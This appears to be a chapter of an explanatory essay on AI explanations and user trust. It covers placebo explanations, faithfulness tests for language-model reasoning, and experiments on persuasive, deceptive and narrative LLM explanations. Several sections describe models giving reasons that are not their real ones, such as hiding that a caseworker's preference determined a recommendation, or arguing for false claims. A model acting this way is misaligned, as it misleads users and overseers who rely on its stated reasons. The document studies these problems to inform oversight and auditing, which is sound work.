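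The two aims can also belong to different people. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) concerns apps that ask patients about their symptoms and advise them where to seek care. Providers explain the advice so that patients will trust it enough to follow it, which reduces the burden on health services, but patients want to know what is causing their symptoms. A patient who reads that her answers suggest low urgency may well stay at home without learning the cause.

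### Explanations without content

In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer's team asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When she said she was in a rush, 94 per cent did. Almost as many, 93 per cent, agreed when she said she had to make copies, a reason that applies to everybody waiting at a photocopier.

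*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with software. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used a phone app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app used the mother's age, weight and height to calculate her nutritional needs, and saw how certain it was of its recommendation.

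| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it reached its results | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Each group had only ten people, so a difference of one or two means nothing, and Eiband and colleagues did not test their results statistically. But the gap between no explanation and an empty one is large enough to take seriously, and so is the result in the second row. That result looks like the illusion of explanatory depth, because the empty texts could not have taught anyone how the algorithm worked.

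Two details of the study complicate the result. Users who got the empty explanation read that they would reach the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This gave no reason for the recommendation but did contain a promise, and some of the people who chose the salad may have responded to that promise. The app was also a mock-up with simulated recommendations, so even the informative explanations described a calculation that nobody had programmed, and the participants had no way to notice this.

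Other experiments had different results. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who read plausible but bogus explanations followed the AI less often. Participants tended to stick to their own intuitions, which people may do more readily with pop songs than with calories. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations of a program's behaviour led to lower trust than no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Explanations that contrasted the program's choice with an alternative led to higher trust than full ones.

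Explanations can also make people trust a program less than they should. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants used a program that classified images. They underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to people, even though they could see how often it was right. If a provider replaced those explanations with ones that looked more sensible, people would probably think the program had improved.

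Eiband and colleagues suggest testing explanations against a placebo, as in drug trials. If a provider compares its explanations only with no explanation and reports that users trusted the tool more, the increase might have come from seeing any explanation at all, whatever it said. Comparing them with text of the same length that explains nothing would show whether the content contributed anything.

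### Incentives and independent checks

A provider makes money when people trust its system, whether or not that trust is justified. It sells the system to a client organisation, which wants its staff to use what it has paid for. Both benefit if caseworkers accept scores without asking many questions. The job-seeker suffers most of the harm from a wrong rating, and the caseworker may be blamed for it.

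Eiband and colleagues quote the computer scientist Adrian Weller's worry that an organisation might offer "an empty explanation as a psychological tool to soothe users". This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, if a company keeps whichever explanation design users find most reassuring.

A provider can also give explanations that make an unfair model look fair. A caseworker who sees only the output and the explanation has nothing to check the explanation against.

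Providers have some reasons to be honest, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. These work best when people discover errors quickly and can trace them to the system. Errors in employment scores may take two years to appear, and a client who never got a training place will not know whether it would have helped her.

Someone outside the company should check explanations against the model itself. A checker with access to the model can change one input at a time and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. She can also test users on cases where the model is wrong, both with the real explanations and with empty ones. Neither test requires the company to publish its formula, so trade secrets are a weak objection.

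How an audit is arranged matters as much as the auditor's access. An auditor chosen and paid by the provider has a reason to be lenient, and an audit covers only the version tested. An organisation with any bargaining power could write an independent test into its contract with the provider, pay for it separately, and require a new one after each major update. Its caseworkers would then have reasons to trust the explanations, and could give those reasons to a client.

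### Why a language model's reasons may not be its real ones

Some users now consult a language model alongside or instead of a program that produces scores. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. When a user asks it to explain an answer, it generates the explanation in the same way. It was trained on vast amounts of writing in which people justify their decisions, so it can readily produce reasons that a sensible person might have had. The process doesn't guarantee that these reasons match what produced the answer.

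Suppose a caseworker asks an assistant whether Maria should take a bookkeeping course, and adds that she would prefer Maria to apply for jobs now. The assistant recommends applying now and cites Maria's steady work record. If the assistant would have recommended the course without knowing the caseworker's preference, then that preference determined the recommendation, even though the explanation doesn't mention it.

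Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the model still has the whole question available when it generates the answer, including the caseworker's opinion, so the written steps may only justify a result that something in the question determined.

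#### How researchers test faithfulness

Nobody can observe a model's real reasons directly, so researchers look for signs that the text and the answer depend on the same things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, surveys the main tests:

| Test | What researchers do | What they expect of a faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added word | Insert a word that changes the answer | It mentions the word |
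| Hint | Add a cue that changes the answer, such as the user's opinion | It mentions the cue |
| Altered reasoning | Change the written steps | The answer changes as well |
| Unlearning | Make the model forget the content of one step | The answer changes as well |
| Internal comparison | Compare the text with activity inside the model | The two correspond |

An employment office could run the hint test itself, because it needs no access to the model's internals. Suppose staff ask the assistant 100 old questions twice, once neutrally and once with a caseworker's opinion added. The answer changes in 20 cases, and the explanation mentions the opinion in five of them. In the other 15, the explanation omits something that changed the answer. Staff can learn little about faithfulness from the 80 unchanged answers. The office would also have to repeat some questions without any opinion to see how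 often answers change by chance.

#### What the tests have shown so far

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have raised doubts about the tests as well as the explanations. According to Sun, other researchers found in 2026 that making a model forget irrelevant or shuffled text could also substantially change its scores on the unlearning test, which dates from 2025. Another 2026 study argued that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because the model could use only a limited amount of computation.

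Sun and her colleagues trained models to do better on one test of written reasoning, then measured them on others to see whether the tests agree. Gains did not consistently carry over, so the tests probably measure different properties. Some of the training also made the reasoning visibly more consistent with the answer, while some hardly changed the text.

A provider that advertises a high faithfulness score has therefore shown that its model does well on one test. Most of the model's explanations may still be faithful, but a user has no established way to tell a faithful one from an unfaithful one by reading it. This supports the Dutch data protection authority's refusal, in its draft guidance, to accept such explanations.

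Sun's thesis also describes attempts to make explanations more faithful. One method identifies the input words that most affected the model's answer, then uses them to guide the explanation. These explanations did better on the added-word test, but they can only be as good as the method that picks out the important words.

### Whether written reasons improve decisions

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped people decide well. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 online participants. Half used census data to judge whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and half judged whether a pupil would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a set of cases the researchers examined, the model's predictions were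 correct for 67 to 69 per cent of the pupils and 72 to 76 per cent of the incomes.

For each kind of data, one group of 40 saw only the prediction. The other three groups also read GPT-4o's explanation of it, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive, depending on the group. The text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it. Each participant made 20 decisions after some practice, and learned after each one whether it was right.

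Marusich and colleagues predicted in a preregistered plan that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and the explanations did not change how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

The explanations changed how much people relied on the AI, but not in the order the researchers expected. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The increase with the somewhat persuasive text fell just short of significance, and the extremely persuasive text, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, seemed to have less effect. An office that banned persuasive language from its assistant's explanations would therefore not have prevented the increase in reliance.

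People relied more on a system that was usually right, but their accuracy did not improve, apparently because they also followed more of its wrong predictions. Those who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In some groups that also saw explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This account is plausible, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, so a further experiment is needed to confirm it. About 30 per cent of people who saw the bare prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23 per cent of those who read persuasive explanations. This finding calls for the same caution, and the difference could be due to chance.

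These results resemble those for conventional models, whose explanations also tend to increase reliance without helping people spot errors. The participants were not professionals, and each explanation was a single text that they could not ask follow-up questions about. GPT-4o is also an older model. The researchers generated explanations with newer models and found the texts similar enough to expect much the same result, but they have not tested the newer explanations on people.

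#### Overestimating the model

People may follow wrong answers because the text gives little sign of the error. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

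One way to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is to pick one of each at random and check which got the higher confidence. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Among people who read the models' ordinary explanations, confidence was higher for the right answer about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The explanations therefore did not convey most of the information in the internal probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

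People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so anyone used to easier questions would have expected higher accuracy. That selection doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording helped more than length. People trusted an answer less when its explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was much closer to the model's real accuracy. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Few knew enough about the subjects to find a better answer, and across the exam experiments people chose the model's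 answer 82 per cent of the time. A warning is more useful to a caseworker, who can look up the rule or ask a colleague.

#### Reasons for false claims

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied explanations that argue for something false. In their experiment, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also read reasons for the verdict. The researchers generated these reasons by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete "This is true because" or "This is false because", regardless of whether the headline was true.

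A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, and adding false reasons raised it by another 0.3. False reasons also lowered belief in true headlines more than a wrong verdict alone did. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably less affected. Reasons that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing, which suggests that readers paid some attention to the argument.

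The researchers also report that deceptive explanations changed people's minds more than honest ones, but this comparison was not part of their registered plan, and the difference may have a simple cause. Someone who already believes a true headline can't become much more confident when an honest explanation confirms it, but can become much less confident when a deceptive one contradicts it. The comparison between verdicts with and without reasons is better evidence. The researchers had also selected GPT-3's better explanations, so the experiment shows the effect of carefully chosen false reasons.

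An assistant that gives a wrong answer by mistake may also supply reasons for it, even though no office would ask it to argue for falsehoods. The caseworker is then in the same position as Danry's participants, except that no researcher tells her afterwards that the answer was wrong.

### What narratives and conversation add

Written explanations have real advantages over charts. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to turn feature attributions into short stories about why a model had reached its prediction. The attributions came from SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. In a credit-scoring survey, 68 people answered each type of question twice, once with a story and once with a chart:

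| Question | Right with a story | Right with a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises why this person got this rating? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two inputs affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The last difference could be due to chance. The largest may be partly due to the study design, because the researchers told GPT-4 to end every story with a summary and then asked people to pick one. The result in the second row is more impressive, since predicting the effect of a changed input is a fair test of a mental model. When participants decided about the loan themselves, they agreed with the model 44.1 per cent of the time with either format. They seem to have understood the model better without deferring to it more, which is what one would want from an explanation.

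Stories can also introduce errors that are not in the chart. In one example from Martens and colleagues, the applicant rents his home, but the story describes him as living in his own house. In a separate survey, members of the public found the stories convincing in 93.2 per cent of cases.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, by Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), measures how common such errors are. Five language models explained unfavourable predictions about 100 people from each of four groups: loan applicants, employees, pupils and law school applicants. The researchers checked whether each explanation gave the correct direction of effect for the three most influential inputs. The best model was right 98.6 per cent of the time and the worst 71.2 per cent.

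Most of these errors were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods, which typically presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. For example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but one small model wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because the opposite sounds more sensible. More women than men had experience in that range, so the text correctly described whether the most important input helped or hurt the employee for 70 per cent of men but only 37 per cent of women. Hiding employees' gender from the language model would not solve this, because the error depends on their experience.

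Some texts contained invented reasons. When the three main inputs all favoured a pupil, two of the models described past difficulties that the pupil had never had. The two most faithful models showed no difference in accuracy between groups, so paying for a better model removes much of this problem. Some unfairness remained, however. When the best model was given the race of law school applicants, 38 per cent of its texts for non-white applicants included a statement that race had played no part, compared with 12 per cent of those for white applicants. Because of the word limit, texts with this statement covered fewer other facts about the applicant.

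When a language model rewrites a SHAP attribution as a story, a caseworker who reads it is relying on both the language model and SHAP to describe the decision-support algorithm correctly. Even a perfect retelling is only as good as the attribution, and attribution methods often disagree with one another.

Unlike a chart or a story, a conversation lets users ask about what they don't understand. In the interviews about the AMS algorithm, people who heard the explanation in conversation asked about the system's purpose as well as its calculation. However, they were talking to a researcher who knew the answers.

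In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 industrial decision-makers solve three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity, using either a language-model assistant or a dashboard of charts. Those with the assistant found the work less demanding overall and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither group was consistently more accurate. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two tools so that users can ask questions and also inspect the data. That suits decision support well, since a caseworker could ask why Maria's score fell and see the changed entry in her record beside the answer.

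### What behaviour documents and system cards can tell a user

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its language models to behave, ranks the instructions an assistant may receive, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of a business that builds a product with the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and priorities the company wants its Claude models to have, including honesty about how certain they are. Under the constitution, the reasoning a model writes should also reflect what really led to its behaviour.

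A user can predict much of an assistant's behavior from such a document. If an employment office has configured its assistant not to discuss individual benefit sanctions, a caseworker who knows OpenAI's ranking will expect a refusal and won't mistake it for a fault. She can also expect the assistant to decline some dangerous requests however she words them, and to aim for accuracy over flattery. Knowing this improves her functional mental model of the assistant.

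However, these documents state aims that developers use in training. A trained model does not execute them as the AMS software executed its cut-off rules, and both companies acknowledge that their models can fall short. For example, a caseworker can know that Anthropic aims for faithful reasoning, where the assistant's stated reasons are its real ones, and still be unable to tell whether her own remark about Maria changed the answer.

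A system card, the report a developer publishes with a major new model, is closer to evidence. It describes how the model was tested and what the tests found, for instance about dangerous abilities, false statements or a tendency to agree with the user. Suppose a card reports that 4 per cent of a model's factual answers were wrong. A caseworker who asks 50 factual questions a week should expect about two wrong answers, provided her questions resemble those in the test. Questions about Austrian benefit rules may well be harder. The developer also runs many of the tests itself and decides what to publish. In addition, the office's assistant may combine the model with instructions and documents that nobody tested together.

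Whatever the error rate, she can't learn from the card which two answers are wrong. To find them, she has to check the answers against something outside the conversation, such as the text of the rule or the client's file. An assistant that cites the exact paragraph makes this check quick, but she still has to open the statute and read it.
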